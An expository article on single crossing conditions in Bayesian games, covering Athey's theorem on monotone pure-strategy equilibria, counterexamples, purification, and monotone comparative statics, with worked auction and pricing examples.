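# Single crossing in Bayesian games: when higher types choose higher actions in equilibrium

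## Games with private information and the search for pure-strategy equilibria

A Bayesian game models a situation in which several players act and each privately knows something that matters to the outcome. Bidders at an auction know what the object is worth to themselves but not to their rivals, and firms setting prices know their own costs but not those of their rivals. John Harsanyi set out the model in 1967–68, and auction theory has become one of its most successful applications.

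In many of these games, one expects a bidder with a higher value to bid more, or a firm with a higher cost to charge more. Proving that an equilibrium with this pattern exists is harder than it looks. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, showed that, in general, one exists if each player's best response rises with that player's private information whenever the opponents' actions rise with theirs.

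### The model, with an auction as the example

A Bayesian game has finitely many players. Each player i privately observes a parameter tᵢ, called the player's type, and then chooses an action aᵢ from those available. The types come from a joint probability distribution that all players know. A payoff function uᵢ gives player i's payoff for every combination of actions and types.

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the players are the bidders and the actions are their bids. The highest bidder gets the object and pays their bid, and the others pay nothing. Economists speak of private values when each bidder's type t is their own value for the object. A winner who bid b then earns t − b, and a loser earns zero. In an auction of drilling rights, each bidder's type is an estimate of how much oil lies underground, so a rival's type also carries information about what the rights are worth.

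Types may also be correlated. A bidder with a high estimate then has reason to think the others have high estimates too. The conditional density f(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) describes what player i believes about the opponents' types t₋ᵢ after observing tᵢ.

A pure strategy is a rule that assigns one action to each type. In the auction it is a bidding function, a plan for every value the bidder might have had. A strategy is monotone if it never assigns a lower action to a higher type. A mixed strategy assigns to each type a probability distribution over actions, so that a bidder with a given value might toss a coin between two bids. (Much of the literature says "behavioral strategy" for this.)

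Suppose the opponents use pure strategies s₋ᵢ. Player i's interim payoff from action a is the expected payoff given the player's own type:

Uᵢ(a, tᵢ) = ∫ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t) f(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) dt₋ᵢ

In the private-value auction, ties aside, the interim payoff to type t from bidding b is (t − b) times the probability that every rival bids below b. A best response is a strategy that maximises the player's expected payoff over all types. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, points out that a pure strategy is a best response exactly when it gives almost every type an action that maximises that type's interim payoff. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others.

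In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, suppose the rival always bids half the rival's value. A bid b of at most 1/2 wins when the rival's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b. A bidder with value t therefore has an interim payoff of 2b(t − b), which peaks at b = t/2. Bidding half one's value is thus a best response to a rival who does the same, so the auction has a pure, monotone equilibrium.

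That equilibrium was easy to find because one could guess it. Guessing usually doesn't work when the bidders draw their values from different distributions, dislike risk, or have correlated types.

### Why look for pure and monotone equilibria

One objection to mixed strategies is that people rarely use a randomising device to make practical decisions. Radner and Rosenthal made this point, as did Milgrom and Weber later, and He, Sun and colleagues (2021) repeat it in *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games*. Monotonicity also yields predictions that data could contradict. Athey notes, for example, that a firm in an oligopoly should have a larger market share when its marginal cost is lower. This need not hold in a mixed equilibrium, or in a pure one where actions go up and down with type.

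A strictly rising bidding function also lets an observer work backwards from bids to values. Let G(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins, and g(b) its derivative. With independent private values the bidder maximises (t − b)G(b), and setting the derivative to zero gives

t = b + G(b)/g(b)

Everything on the right can in principle be estimated from a record of bids. In the uniform example, G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, so t = 2b, as expected. But the formula assumes that the bids come from an equilibrium. If the auction has no pure-strategy equilibrium, the first-order condition does not describe how bidders behave, and the values it yields are meaningless. An existence theorem is therefore needed before the formula can be used.

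### A game with no pure-strategy equilibrium

Mixed equilibria exist under more general conditions than pure equilibria do. In Harsanyi's framework, they exist when there are finitely many types and actions. For infinitely many types, Milgrom and Weber (1985) proved existence in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, assuming that payoffs are continuous and that types are not too dependent on one another, which rules out perfect correlation, for instance.

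The classic counterexample, from Radner and Rosenthal's *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* (1982), is a version of matching pennies. Each player chooses low or high. If the choices match, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar, and otherwise neither pays. The players' types don't affect these payments and only provide information about each other. They are uniformly distributed on the triangle 0 ≤ t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ 1, so player 1 knows that t₂ lies between t₁ and 1, and player 2 knows that t₁ lies between 0 and t₂.

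Suppose first that player 2 uses a monotone strategy, playing low if their type is below some c and high if it is above c. A player 1 with type t₁ below c expects player 2 to play high with probability (1 − c)/(1 − t₁), which rises with t₁. Player 1 wants to match player 2's action, so the best reply is to play high once t₁ passes 2c − 1, which is also a monotone strategy.

Suppose player 1 uses a monotone strategy that switches from low to high at d. A player 2 with type t₂ above d expects player 1 to play high with probability (t₂ − d)/t₂, which also rises with t₂. Player 2 wants to avoid a match, so plays high below 2d and low above it. If d is 0.3, for example, player 2 switches from high to low at 0.6. Player 2's best response never rises with type, so it can be monotone only if it is constant. A constant strategy cannot be part of an equilibrium either, because player 1 would match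 it and player 2 would then want to switch.

This rules out monotone equilibria. To rule out every pure equilibrium, we can label the two actions +1 and −1. Their product is +1 when the players match and −1 when they do not, so player 1 wants to maximize the average product and player 2 wants to minimize it. Player 1's best response is to choose the action that player 2 takes more often over the types from t₁ to 1, which makes the average product at least zero. Player 2's best response is to choose the opposite of the action that player 1 takes more often over the types from 0 to t₂, which makes the average product at most zero. In equilibrium it must therefore be exactly zero, which is possible only if player 2 takes the two actions equally often over every range from t₁ to 1.

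Player 2 would then have to play high on exactly half of every interval of types, however short. No pure strategy does this, because any set of types with positive probability fills nearly all of some short enough interval. Randomizing meets the requirement. If every type of both players tosses a fair coin to choose an action, neither player can gain by deviating, so this is the mixed equilibrium.

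According to *Affiliation and Dependence in Economic Models*, a first-price auction may also have no pure-strategy equilibrium when types are dependent, even though mixed-strategy equilibria exist.

### Purification and its limits

Before Athey, the main way to show that a pure equilibrium exists was to prove that a mixed one exists and then purify it. Purification replaces each player's randomisation with a pure strategy that looks the same to everybody else.

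In matching pennies, a player's private type can replace a coin toss when the types are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose each player chooses high if their own type exceeds 1/2 and low otherwise. An opponent of any type then faces high and low with equal probability. The type cannot replace the coin toss on the triangle, because each player's own type gives information about the other's.

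Radner and Rosenthal proved the general result for finitely many players and actions. The result requires each player's type to be independent of the other players' types and payoffs, and to have an atomless distribution, meaning that no single type has positive probability. Milgrom and Weber relaxed independence slightly by allowing types to be correlated through a common state, such as the condition of the market, as long as the state takes finitely many values and the types are independent once it is fixed. A player's payoff may depend on the state and on their own type, but not directly on other players' types.

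These restrictions are easier to understand from the mathematics underneath. Khan, Rath and Sun (2006), in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*, derive both results from a theorem of 1951 in statistical decision theory. Take a mixed strategy over finitely many actions, and finitely many atomless measures on the set of types. The theorem supplies a pure strategy that gives each action the same total weight as the mixed strategy did, under every one of those measures. In the games of Milgrom and Weber, opponents care only about how a player's actions are distributed in each common state. There are finitely many states, hence finitely many measures to match. The pure strategy can also preserve the player's own expected payoff, and then the equilibrium survives the replacement. (Milgrom and Weber credited the 1951 work with a slightly stronger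 statement than it contains, and Khan and colleagues proved the missing part.)

This argument fails under general correlation because every type of the opponent holds a different belief, so there is a continuum of measures to match, as in the triangle example. It also fails when payoffs depend directly on others' types. For example, a bidder for drilling rights cares about both how often rivals bid high and which types do so.

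M. Ali Khan and Yeneng Sun showed in the 1990s that, when types are independent and payoffs are continuous, pure-strategy equilibria exist for countably infinite action sets but may not exist for uncountable ones. *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria* (Khan, Rath and Sun, 1999) presents a game with two players, private values, independent uniform types between 0 and 1, and actions between −1 and 1. A player of type t has only two sensible actions, t and −t. One player wants to match the sign towards which the opponent's actions lean, and the other wants to choose the opposite sign.

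This is matching pennies again, except that the action now encodes the type. In equilibrium, for every s up to 1/2, half of the types below s would have to make the positive choice and half the negative one. This again requires a set of types that contains half of every interval, and no such set exists.

Later work has established pure-strategy equilibria in many more games. One approach uses type spaces with a much richer collection of measurable sets, the best known being Loeb spaces, though He and colleagues object that this excludes the type spaces economists ordinarily use. Barelli and Duggan's (2015) *Purification of Bayes Nash equilibrium with correlated types and interdependent payoffs* extends purification to a large class of finite-action games with such types and payoffs. Also for finite actions, He and Sun's (2018) *Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* identifies a condition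 that is sufficient and, in a precise sense, necessary for these equilibria to exist. Roughly, each player's type must contain some detail that has no bearing on the other players' payoffs once those payoffs are weighted by the density of types, so that the player can choose among actions using that detail instead of a coin toss.

*Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* establishes that approximate pure equilibria exist under weaker conditions on information. In the triangle example, each player could alternate between low and high over a thousand thin slices of types, which would leave the opponent very little to exploit. But an observer who saw the action would learn almost nothing about the type. Even with exact purification, any half of the types can play high in the independent version of matching pennies. Purification therefore gives no reason to expect that higher types take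 higher actions.

Athey looks for an equilibrium directly among monotone strategies, without first going through mixed strategies. The single crossing condition applies to each player's interim payoff when all opponents use monotone strategies, and it guarantees that the player then has a monotone best response. With finitely many actions, a monotone strategy is a step function fully described by the types at which it jumps, so the search takes place in a finite-dimensional space. Types need not be independent, and payoffs may depend directly on the types of others. Actions need not be strategic complements, as they must be in Xavier Vives's earlier existence theorem, which does not cover first-price auctions. The triangle game fails the condition because player 2's best response falls, and the Khan and Sun counterexamples also fail it. For games with continuous payoffs that satisfy the condition,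 Athey proves that a monotone equilibrium exists even when the actions form a continuum.

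## Single crossing for one decision maker

When the opponents' strategies are fixed, a player in a Bayesian game faces an ordinary maximisation problem. A player of type t picks an action x to maximise a function h(x, t), which in the auction is the interim payoff. Whether the best x rises with t depends only on h.

Calculus gives an answer when h is smooth and strictly concave in x and the best action x*(t) lies strictly inside the feasible range. The derivative hₓ is then zero at x*(t) for every t, and differentiating that equation with respect to t gives

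x*′(t) = −hₓₜ / hₓₓ

The denominator is negative, so the best action rises if hₓₜ is positive. In the uniform auction, where h(b, t) = 2b(t − b), the cross derivative is 2 and the second derivative in b is −4, so the best bid rises by half a unit for each one-unit increase in value.

The conclusion often holds without these assumptions. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, considers a monopolist whose marginal cost falls. The monopolist's best output does not fall, whatever the demand curve, but the calculus argument needs profit to be concave, which restricts demand. The method also cannot be used when there are finitely many actions. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a condition that needs neither derivatives nor concavity and is, in a sense made precise below, necessary and sufficient.

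### The single crossing property

Suppose a bid of 0.2 wins with probability 0.3 and a bid of 0.4 wins with probability 0.6. A risk-neutral bidder, who cares only about the average payoff, gets 0.3(t − 0.2) from the low bid and 0.6(t − 0.4) from the high one, where t is the bidder's value. The gain from bidding high is 0.3t − 0.18, so every type above 0.6 prefers the higher bid. For example, a bidder with value 0.5 loses 0.03 by bidding high, a bidder with value 0.6 gets 0.12 either way, and a bidder with value 0.8 gains 0.06.

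The single crossing property requires this pattern for every pair of actions. For any x′ > x and any t′ > t, it has a weak half and a strict half:

- if h(x′, t) ≥ h(x, t), then h(x′, t′) ≥ h(x, t′)
- if h(x′, t) > h(x, t), then h(x′, t′) > h(x, t′)

As the type rises, the sign of the gain h(x′, t) − h(x, t) can change from negative to zero to positive, but not in the other direction. The gain may stay at zero over a range of types. The weak half of the condition rules out a gain that reaches zero and then becomes negative, and the strict half rules out a gain that is positive and then returns to zero.

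Single crossing is a property of payoff plotted against type, with one curve for each action. The curve for a higher action can cross the curve for a lower action at most once, and only from below. If payoff is instead plotted against the action, with one curve for each type, the curves may cross any number of times.

### Increasing differences and log-supermodularity

In the example the gain from the higher bid rises steadily with the value. A function has increasing differences if, for every x′ > x and t′ > t,

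h(x′, t′) − h(x, t′) ≥ h(x′, t) − h(x, t)

If the gain was at least zero for type t, it is at least zero for t′, and likewise with "more than zero", so increasing differences imply single crossing. For a smooth h on intervals, the condition is equivalent to hₓₜ ≥ 0. Moving the terms around gives

h(x′, t′) + h(x, t) ≥ h(x′, t) + h(x, t′)

which is the definition of a supermodular function of two real variables. With one action variable and one type variable, supermodularity and increasing differences are the same thing.

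Log-supermodularity is the corresponding condition on ratios. A nonnegative h is log-supermodular if

h(x′, t′) h(x, t) ≥ h(x′, t) h(x, t′)

When h is strictly positive, we can divide and read this as a statement that the ratio h(x′, t)/h(x, t) never falls as t rises. Once the ratio has reached 1 it stays at or above 1, and once above 1 it stays above, which is single crossing again. The derivative test is that the cross derivative of ln h is nonnegative. (Where h can be zero, the strict half may fail, because a ratio with zero in it has nothing to say about which action is better.)

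Neither condition implies the other. The function x + t, for positive x and t, has increasing differences but is not log-supermodular. Conversely, suppose a bidder likes risk and gets utility z² from a surplus of z. For values above 0.4, where both bids leave a surplus, the two bids now give expected utilities of 0.3(t − 0.2)² and 0.6(t − 0.4)². The gain from bidding high falls from −0.021 at a value of 0.5 to −0.024 at 0.6, which violates increasing differences. But the ratio of the two payoffs, 2(t − 0.4)²/(t − 0.2)², rises throughout, so the payoff is log-supermodular. The ratio passes 1 at about 0.88, so this bidder switches to the higher bid only once, at a higher value than the risk-neutral bidder does.

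Single crossing depends only on how each type ranks the actions. It therefore still holds after any strictly increasing transformation of h, even a different one for each type, while increasing differences may not. Athey gives the example h(x, t) = u(xt − c(x)), which has single crossing for every strictly increasing u. One way to check for single crossing is therefore to look for a strictly increasing transformation of h that has increasing differences.

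Sarver takes the logarithm of profit for a firm that sets a price p, has unit cost c and faces demand p^(−α), where α measures how sensitive buyers are to price. Profit is p^(−α)(p − c), which has neither increasing nor decreasing differences in p and α. Its logarithm, −α ln p + ln(p − c), has the cross derivative −1/p, which is negative, so the best price falls as buyers become more sensitive. With a unit cost of 1, the best price is 2 when α is 2 and 1.5 when α is 3.

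Because single crossing depends only on how each type ranks actions, it can fail when we add a term to h, even one that is the same for every type. Suppose the risk-loving bidder also gets 0.11 units of utility per unit of the bid, perhaps from the pleasure of bidding high. This adds 0.022 to every type's gain from the higher bid. The gain becomes 0.001 at a value of 0.5 and −0.002 at 0.6, so only the lower type now prefers the higher bid.

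The same trick works whenever increasing differences fail. If the gain from x′ over x is larger for t than for t′, subtracting a suitable linear term makes it positive for t and negative for t′. So, as Sarver proves, h(x, t) − px has single crossing for every real number p if and only if h has increasing differences. This matters in games because a player's interim payoff is an average over the opponents' types, which involves adding payoffs together.

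### The Spence–Mirrlees condition

Economists used a version of single crossing long before 1994. It goes back to James Mirrlees's work on income tax and Michael Spence's on education as a signal of ability, both from the early 1970s. In Spence's model, a worker chooses an amount of education and gets a wage that depends on it, and education is less costly to more able workers.

In general, let U(x, y, t) be the payoff to type t from an action x together with a second good y, such as a wage, that every type likes. The Spence–Mirrlees condition is that the ratio Uₓ/Uᵧ never falls as t rises, so a higher type needs no more extra y than a lower type to accept the same small increase in x. If the ratio strictly rises, the indifference curves of two types cross at most once, which is the usual meaning of "single crossing" in most textbooks.

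The bidder fits this description, with the bid as x and the probability of winning as y. The payoff is (t − b)p, and for bids below the value the ratio is −p/(t − b), which rises with t. Suppose a bid of 0.2 wins with probability 0.3 and a bid of 0.4 wins with probability 0.6. To be willing to bid 0.4 instead of 0.2, a bidder with value 0.5 would need a winning probability of at least 0.9, a bidder with value 0.6 would need 0.6, and a bidder with value 0.8 would need 0.45. Only bidders with values of 0.6 or more are therefore willing to make the higher bid.

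To see why the condition implies single crossing in general, suppose type t weakly prefers (x′, y′) to (x, y), where x′ is the higher action. Assuming that t's indifference curve through (x, y) extends as far as x′, let (x′, y″) be the point it reaches there. Moving along the curve to this point leaves a higher type at least as well off, since the higher type needs no more compensation than t for raising the action. Because t weakly prefers (x′, y′) to (x′, y″), y″ is at most y′. So the higher type also weakly prefers (x′, y′) to (x, y), and strictly if t does.

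This works for any schedule y(x) that links the action to the second good, provided that all types face the same schedule. Bidders with correlated types face different schedules, because a bidder with a high value expects stronger rivals and so a lower probability of winning with the same bid.

### The strong set order and the monotonicity theorem

A type may have several best actions. For example, if the only bids allowed are 0.2 and 0.4, both are best for the bidder with value 0.6. To say that best actions rise with the type, we therefore need a way to rank sets of best actions.

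A set A is at least as high as a set B in the strong set order if, for any a in A and b in B, the larger of the two belongs to A and the smaller belongs to B. For example, {0.2, 0.4} is above {0.2}, and {0.4} is above both. For sets with one element each, this is the usual order on numbers. The sets may overlap, but an element of B can exceed an element of A only if both elements belong to both sets. So {2, 4} is not above {1, 3}, even though its smallest and largest elements are higher, because 3 exceeds 2 and is not in {2, 4}.

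We can now state Milgrom and Shannon's theorem for actions and types that are real numbers. *The function h has the single crossing property if and only if, for every set S of feasible actions, the set of actions in S that maximise h(x, t) rises with t in the strong set order.*

The "if" direction needs only two-element sets. Let S = {x, x′} with x′ > x. If x′ is at least as good as x for type t, then x′ is among the best actions for t. Since the best actions rise with type, x′ is also among the best for the higher type t′, which is the weak half of single crossing. For the strict half, suppose x′ is strictly better than x for t. If x were among the best actions for t′, the strong set order would require x to be among the best for t too, which it isn't. So x′ is also strictly better than x for t′.

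For the other direction, assume single crossing and take t < t′. Let x be a best action for t and z a best action for t′. If x ≤ z, there is nothing to prove, so suppose x > z. Type t weakly prefers x to z, so by the weak half t′ does too, and x is also a best action for t′. If z were not a best action for t, then t would strictly prefer x to z. By the strict half, t′ would too, which contradicts z being a best action for t′. So both actions are best for both types, as the strong set order requires.

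Donald Topkis had already proved in 1978 that best actions rise with type under increasing differences. The single-crossing argument has the same structure as his, but it uses only the signs of gains, where his compares their sizes.

When an action has several components, the theorem also requires quasisupermodularity, a condition on how the components complement one another. This condition matters for McAdams's extension to several dimensions. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, relax it for comparisons between just two problems, such as a firm's choice under a tax and under a subsidy. It is enough that one problem between the two satisfies the condition, which in this example is the firm's choice with neither tax nor subsidy. Every function of a single real-valued choice is quasisupermodular, so their result does not change the single crossing condition.

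The theorem doesn't guarantee that a best action exists. If a rival always bids 0.5 and a coin decides ties, a bidder with value 0.8 wants to bid just over 0.5, but for every such bid there is a slightly lower one that also wins, so the set of best bids is empty. An empty set counts as both above and below every other set, so the theorem holds but implies nothing about this bidder.

### Indifference and falling strategies

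Suppose now that the rival never bids below 0.3. Bids of 0.1 and 0.2 never win, so both are optimal for a bidder whose value is below 0.3. The bidder could choose 0.2 for values below 0.15 and 0.1 for values between 0.15 and 0.3. This strategy is optimal but falls with the type, even though the payoffs have single crossing.

If a lower type chooses x and a higher type chooses a smaller action, the theorem implies that both actions are best for both types. With finitely many actions, a player can therefore get a monotone strategy by choosing the largest best action for every type, or the smallest for every type. So single crossing ensures that a monotone best response exists, but not that every best response is monotone.

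To make every optimal strategy monotone, we need strict single crossing: for x′ > x and t′ > t,

if h(x′, t) ≥ h(x, t), then h(x′, t′) > h(x, t′)

Under strict single crossing, the gain from a higher action cannot stay at zero over a range of types. If t has a best action x and a higher type t′ has a smaller best action z, then t weakly prefers x to z, so t′ strictly prefers x to z, which contradicts z being best for t′. Shannon (1995), in *Weak and strong monotone comparative statics*, gives a weak condition that guarantees some rising selection of best actions and a strong condition that rules out falling selections.

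For the risk-neutral bidder, the gain from raising the bid from b to b′, and with it the probability of winning from p to p′, is

t(p′ − p) − (b′p′ − bp)

The gain from choosing the higher bid strictly rises with t as long as that bid wins more often. An optimal bid can therefore fall as t rises only between bids that win equally often, such as bids that never win.

Even strict single crossing allows the best action to stay constant as the type rises. When the only bids are 0.2 and 0.4, every bidder with a value between 0.2 and 0.6 bids 0.2, and an observer who sees that bid learns only that the value is in that range. To show that choices strictly rise, Edlin and Shannon (1998), in *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics*, use a stronger, differential version of single crossing and argue from first-order conditions. When actions form a continuum, hₓ is zero at an interior best action.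 If hₓ strictly rises with the type, it is positive at that action for any higher type, who therefore does better with a slightly higher action.

### When the feasible set is fixed

The theorem makes single crossing necessary only if best actions must rise for every feasible set, including every set of two actions. A game's rules fix each player's action set, and the player's best actions may rise over that set without single crossing. *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici, 2009) gives a weaker condition for such cases.

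One of their examples is a firm that must choose its capacity x before it knows demand s. Each unit of capacity costs D, each unit of output sells for 1 and costs c(s) to make, and the firm sells the smaller of x and s. Profit rises linearly with capacity until capacity equals demand and then falls at the rate D, so the best capacity at demand s is x = s.

Suppose D is 0.3. When demand is 10, let production cost 0.1 per unit, and when demand is 12, let it cost 0.6. The profits are then:

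| Capacity | Profit when demand is 10 | Profit when demand is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

The best capacity rises from 10 to 12 as demand goes from low to high. But single crossing fails, because a capacity of 14 is better than 7 when demand is low and worse when demand is high. If the firm could build only 7 or 14, its best choice would fall from 14 to 7 as demand rose.

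The interval dominance order excludes comparisons like this one. It applies the two halves of single crossing to a pair x′ > x only if x′ is at least as good for type t as every feasible action between x and x′. A capacity of 14 is worse than 10 when demand is 10, so the condition does not apply to the pair 7 and 14. Quah and Strulovici prove that under this weaker condition the best actions rise in the strong set order whenever the feasible set is an interval, meaning that it contains every action between any two of its members. The converse also holds if the higher type has a best action in every interval between two actions.

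They also give a derivative test. On an interval of actions, with payoffs smooth enough to be recovered from their derivatives, it is enough to find a positive function α(x) that never falls and satisfies

hₓ(x, t′) ≥ α(x) hₓ(x, t)

If α is constant, this gives ordinary single crossing. Letting α rise extends the condition to problems such as deciding when to stop a project. Suppose a project earns 100 after one year, costs 110 after two, and can be stopped at any time. At a discount rate of 20%, the two payments together are worth about 7, so the owner would rather run the project through the second year than never start. At 5%, they are worth about −4.5, so the owner would rather never start. If we treat a more patient owner as a higher type, single crossing fails.

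Both owners would nevertheless do best to stop after the first payment. A lower discount rate never makes the best stopping time earlier, however often the cash flow changes sign. Before an impatient owner's best stopping time, later gains must cover any remaining losses, and a patient owner gives those later gains more weight. In the test, α(x) = e^((δ − δ′)x) represents this extra weight, where δ is the higher discount rate and δ′ the lower one.

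## Athey's single crossing condition and when expected payoffs satisfy it

In a game, a player's interim payoff depends on the opponents' strategies, so whether it has the single crossing property can depend on them too. Let Uᵢ(a, tᵢ; s₋ᵢ) be the interim payoff to player i with type tᵢ from action a when the opponents use the strategies s₋ᵢ. Athey's single crossing condition (SCC) is then:

*For every player i and every list s₋ᵢ of monotone strategies for the opponents, Uᵢ(a, tᵢ; s₋ᵢ) has the single crossing property in a and tᵢ.*

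Milgrom and Shannon's theorem then implies that a player's best actions rise with type in the strong set order whenever all opponents use monotone strategies. The SCC does not restrict the best response to an opponent whose actions fall with type.

For example, suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action, high or low, and 0 otherwise. Their types lie between 0 and 1. With probability 0.8 both types are on the same side of 1/2, and the types are otherwise uniform. If the opponent plays high above 1/2 and low below it, a player with a type above 1/2 expects the high action with probability 0.8 and so plays high, while a player with a type below 1/2 plays low. If the opponent does the reverse, the best response is to play low above 1/2 and high below it. The game still satisfies the SCC, which only applies when opponents use nondecreasing strategies. Against an opponent who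 switches from low to high at any point, types above 1/2 gain at least as much from playing high instead of low as types below 1/2 do.

The SCC also doesn't require a player to act more aggressively when the opponents do. Take two firms that choose quantities q₁ and q₂ and sell at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1 has a unit cost c₁, which only it knows, and its best output is

q₁ = (1 − c₁ − E[q₂ | c₁]) / 2

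If the two costs are independent, firm 2's expected output does not depend on c₁. Firm 1 therefore produces more when its cost is lower, and the game satisfies the SCC if we count a lower cost as a higher type. This holds even though firm 1 cuts its output when firm 2 expands. The SCC compares two types of one player while holding the opponents' strategies fixed, whereas strategic complementarity compares one player's responses to two different strategies.

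### How single crossing can fail on average

Now suppose that the firms' costs are correlated, perhaps because they buy the same inputs. A firm with a low cost then expects its rival to have a low cost too, and therefore to produce a lot. If the rival's expected output rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as c₁ falls from 0.3 to 0.2, firm 1's best output falls from 0.25 to 0.2, because the increase in the rival's expected output outweighs the reduction in firm 1's own cost.

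In general, let Δ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) be player i's gain from a higher action a′ over a lower action a when the opponents have types t₋ᵢ and follow their strategies. The expected gain is

Uᵢ(a′, tᵢ; s₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(a, tᵢ; s₋ᵢ) = ∫ Δ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) f(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) dt₋ᵢ

The player's own type appears twice on the right, in the gain and in the beliefs that weight it. One way to limit its effect on beliefs is to assume that types reveal little about each other, as Robin Mason and Ákos Valentinyi do in their work on unique equilibria.

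But even when beliefs don't change with type, single crossing can disappear in the averaging. Suppose a player has three possible types and doesn't know which of two equally likely states has occurred. The state might be the type of an opponent, for instance. The gains from the higher action are:

| | Low type | Middle type | High type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in state A | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Gain in state B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
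| Average gain | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

In each state, the gain crosses zero at most once, from below, so a player who knew the state would have a monotone best response. But the average gain is positive for the low type, negative for the middle type and positive for the high type, so only the middle type chooses the lower action. The average depends on the sizes of the gains as well as their signs, while single crossing depends only on the signs. The gain in state B therefore satisfies single crossing because it is positive for every type, even though it drops from 4 to 1 between the low and middle types.

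Increasing differences rule out such a drop. If types are independent, every type of player i averages Δ over the opponents' types with the same weights. So if Δ never falls as tᵢ rises, whatever the opponents' types, the average never falls either. This holds whether or not the opponents' strategies are monotone. The argument applies to the first-price auction with risk-neutral bidders and independent private values, where the gain from raising a bid never falls as the bidder's value rises.

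### Affiliated types

When types are correlated, we need a condition on how beliefs change with type. The standard one is affiliation, which Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber brought into auction theory in 1982. For two lists of types t and t′, let the join t ∨ t′ contain the larger of each player's two types and the meet t ∧ t′ the smaller. Types with a joint density f are affiliated if, for all t and t′,

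f(t ∨ t′) f(t ∧ t′) ≥ f(t) f(t′)

With two players, this means that for t₁′ > t₁ and t₂′ > t₂,

f(t₁′, t₂′) f(t₁, t₂) ≥ f(t₁′, t₂) f(t₁, t₂′)

The two types are both high or both low on the left side of the inequality, and one is high and the other low on the right. In the matching game above, the density is 1.6 where the types are on the same side of 1/2 and 0.4 elsewhere, so the types are affiliated. Independent types satisfy the condition with equality.

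Affiliation also restricts how a player's beliefs change with the player's own type. When player 1's type rises from t₁ to t₁′, the probability that player 1 assigns to each type t₂ is multiplied by f(t₂ | t₁′)/f(t₂ | t₁), and affiliation requires that this factor never fall as t₂ rises.

Athey derives sufficient conditions for the SCC from five facts:

1. A function of one action and one type has single crossing if it is supermodular, or if it is positive and log-supermodular.
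2. Sums of supermodular functions are supermodular, and products of log-supermodular functions are log-supermodular.
3. Replacing any variable with a nondecreasing function of that variable preserves both properties.
4. Types are affiliated exactly when their joint density is log-supermodular, apart from sets of probability zero.
5. Suppose the types are affiliated. If h(x, t) is supermodular in x and each player's type, its expectation given tᵢ is supermodular in x and tᵢ. If h is log-supermodular in x and all the types together, its expectation given tᵢ is log-supermodular in x and tᵢ.

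We consider only opponents with monotone strategies because Fact 3 then lets us replace each opponent's action with that opponent's strategy. The result is a function of types that still has the right properties.

### Supermodular payoffs

Athey's Theorem 3 applies to games with strategic complements. *If types are affiliated, and each player's payoff is supermodular in all the actions and in the player's own action paired with each player's type, the game satisfies the SCC.*

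Under these assumptions, the gain Δ from a higher action rises with the player's own type and with the opponents' types and actions. Since the opponents use monotone strategies, their actions rise with their types. A higher tᵢ therefore raises the expected gain in two ways. It raises Δ for each t₋ᵢ, and it shifts probability towards higher t₋ᵢ, where Δ is larger.

The second effect doesn't require affiliation. Athey points out that for supermodular payoffs, a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the probability of every upper set of opponents' type profiles never falls as tᵢ rises. A profile lists one type for each opponent, and a set of profiles is an upper set if raising any type in a profile keeps that profile in the set. With one opponent, the assumption means that the probability of a type above any given level never falls as tᵢ rises.

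Vives had already proved that these games have pure equilibria. Theorem 3 adds that at least one of them is monotone.

The quantity-setting firms don't fit Theorem 3 directly, because each firm gains less from expanding when the other expands. With two firms, we can reverse the order of firm 2's outputs so that "higher" means producing less. For firm 2's strategy to be monotone, we must also reverse the order of its types, so that a higher type has a higher cost. The theorem then requires a low cost for firm 1 to go with a high cost for firm 2, or the costs to be independent. It doesn't cover costs that move together, as in the example where single crossing failed.

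### Log-supermodular payoffs and price competition

Theorem 4 uses ratios in place of differences. *If types are affiliated, and each player's payoff is nonnegative and log-supermodular in all the actions and types together, the game satisfies the SCC.*

After we substitute monotone strategies for the opponents' actions, the payoff is log-supermodular in the player's own action and all the types. The conditional density f(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) is also log-supermodular, because it is the joint density divided by a function of tᵢ alone, which preserves log-supermodularity. The product of the payoff and the density is therefore log-supermodular, and by fact 5 it remains so after we integrate over the opponents' types.

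The last step needs justification because a sum of log-supermodular functions need not be log-supermodular. It works here because the product is also log-supermodular in the variables we integrate over, so a higher action and a higher own type both shift relative weight towards opponents' high types.

Athey's main example is price competition between firms with differentiated products. Firm i has unit cost tᵢ, sets price aᵢ and earns

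(aᵢ − tᵢ) Dᵢ(a)

where Dᵢ(a) is demand for its product at the prices a. The logarithm of the margin has cross derivative 1/(aᵢ − tᵢ)², which is positive, so the margin is log-supermodular wherever price exceeds cost. Demand is log-supermodular if it becomes less elastic when rivals raise their prices, so that a given price increase loses a smaller share of sales. Many standard demand functions have this property, including logit demand and demand with a constant elasticity of substitution.

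Suppose demand for firm 1's product is p₂/p₁², where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. With a unit cost of 1, firm 1 earns 0.25p₂ at a price of 2 and 0.1875p₂ at a price of 4. Raising the price from 2 to 4 lowers profit by 0.0625p₂. This loss grows with the rival's price, so the payoff is not supermodular and Theorem 3 doesn't apply. But whatever the rival charges, the profit at 4 is 0.75 times the profit at 2. With a unit cost of 1.5, it is 1.25 times the profit at 2, so the firm prefers the higher price. At either cost, the firm's beliefs about its rival affect its expected profit without changing which price is better.

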